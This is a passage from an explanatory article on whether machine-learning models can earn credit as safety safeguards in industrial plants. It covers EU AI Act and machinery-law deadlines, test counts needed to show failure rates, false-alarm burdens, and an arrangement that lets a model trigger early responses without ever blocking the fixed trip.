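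The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

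As adopted in 2023, the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A constraint model that retrains daily could fall under this rule if it performs a safety function in a machine. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the Omnibus removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery, so a manufacturer should need one assessment instead of two. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

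None of these laws assigns a learned model a failure rate. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, logging, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. A model that meets these requirements could still receive no credit in a layer-of-protection calculation, because compliance does not establish how often the model would fail or whether it shares a sensor with the controller.

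### Can a learned model earn safety credit?

Many safety engineers would give credit only to simple, independent safeguards that technicians can test. A pressure switch has one input and one threshold, so a technician can confirm that it works by raising the pressure and watching it act. A network with 50 inputs has far too many input combinations to test, and a correct output for one combination is weak evidence about the others. The experiments with incorrect models support this caution, because a margin that covered 95% of errors under one controller covered as little as 3% under another.

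One argument for learned safeguards is that a fixed trip can act too late. In a hypothetical reactor that has begun to overheat, the excess temperature doubles every five minutes, damage begins at 80°C above normal, and emergency cooling takes 15 minutes to work. A fixed trip at 20°C above normal leaves ten minutes before damage begins. Ordinary operation swings by up to 12°C, so the owner cannot set the trip much lower, and even a trip at 12°C would leave less than 14 minutes. A model that recognises the overheating pattern from several readings when the excess is 5°C leaves 20 minutes.

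In this example, though, a simpler safeguard might work nearly as well. A trip that acts when the temperature rises by 1°C a minute would leave about 17 minutes, provided ordinary swings are slower. A technician could test it in an afternoon. The case for a learned model is stronger when the warning signs are spread over many readings and no short formula captures them.

Regulators have acknowledged such benefits. The three nuclear agencies expect that AI could help manage risks by analysing large volumes of data, according to World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. CISA is cautious, but it expects that as operators gain experience, safety thresholds in software can shift from fixed setpoints to detecting more sophisticated faults.

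Modest credit also requires less testing than one might expect. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails at most one time in ten, engineers need 29 independent tests without a failure. To show that it fails at most one time in a hundred, they need 299. A company with a good simulator or a test rig could run that many, but it is difficult to choose tests that represent the emergencies the plant will have. If the simulator leaves out fouled heat exchangers, for example, passing all 299 tests gives no evidence of how the model will handle fouling.

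The test results also apply only to the version tested. The nuclear agencies consider quick retraining a potential advantage of AI, but a model that changes every night, like the one in the Trane trials, would need new evidence after each change. An owner who wants credit for the model would probably have to freeze it and treat each update as a modification to a safety system.

False alarms are another obstacle. A model that checks the plant every five minutes makes about 105,000 checks a year. If it wrongly predicts danger in 1% of them, a plant with one real emergency a year would also get about 1,050 false alarms. Operators would soon ignore the model, and if it could shut the plant down automatically, the owner would disconnect it. Reducing false alarms to one a year requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, and a model tuned to raise so few alarms may miss the early signs of danger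 it was meant to detect.

A plant owner can get much of the benefit without settling the dispute by letting the learned model trigger a safe response before the fixed trip would, but never letting it block or delay that trip. Where shutdown is safe, a wrong prediction then means lost production, and the accident calculation still relies only on the trip. In a server room, the early response would have to be extra cooling.

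This arrangement could also produce the evidence needed to claim credit later. Each time the plant approaches its limit, the owner can record whether the model gave a warning and how early. The record has to come from a sensor that the model does not use, because a fault in a shared sensor could hide a missed warning.
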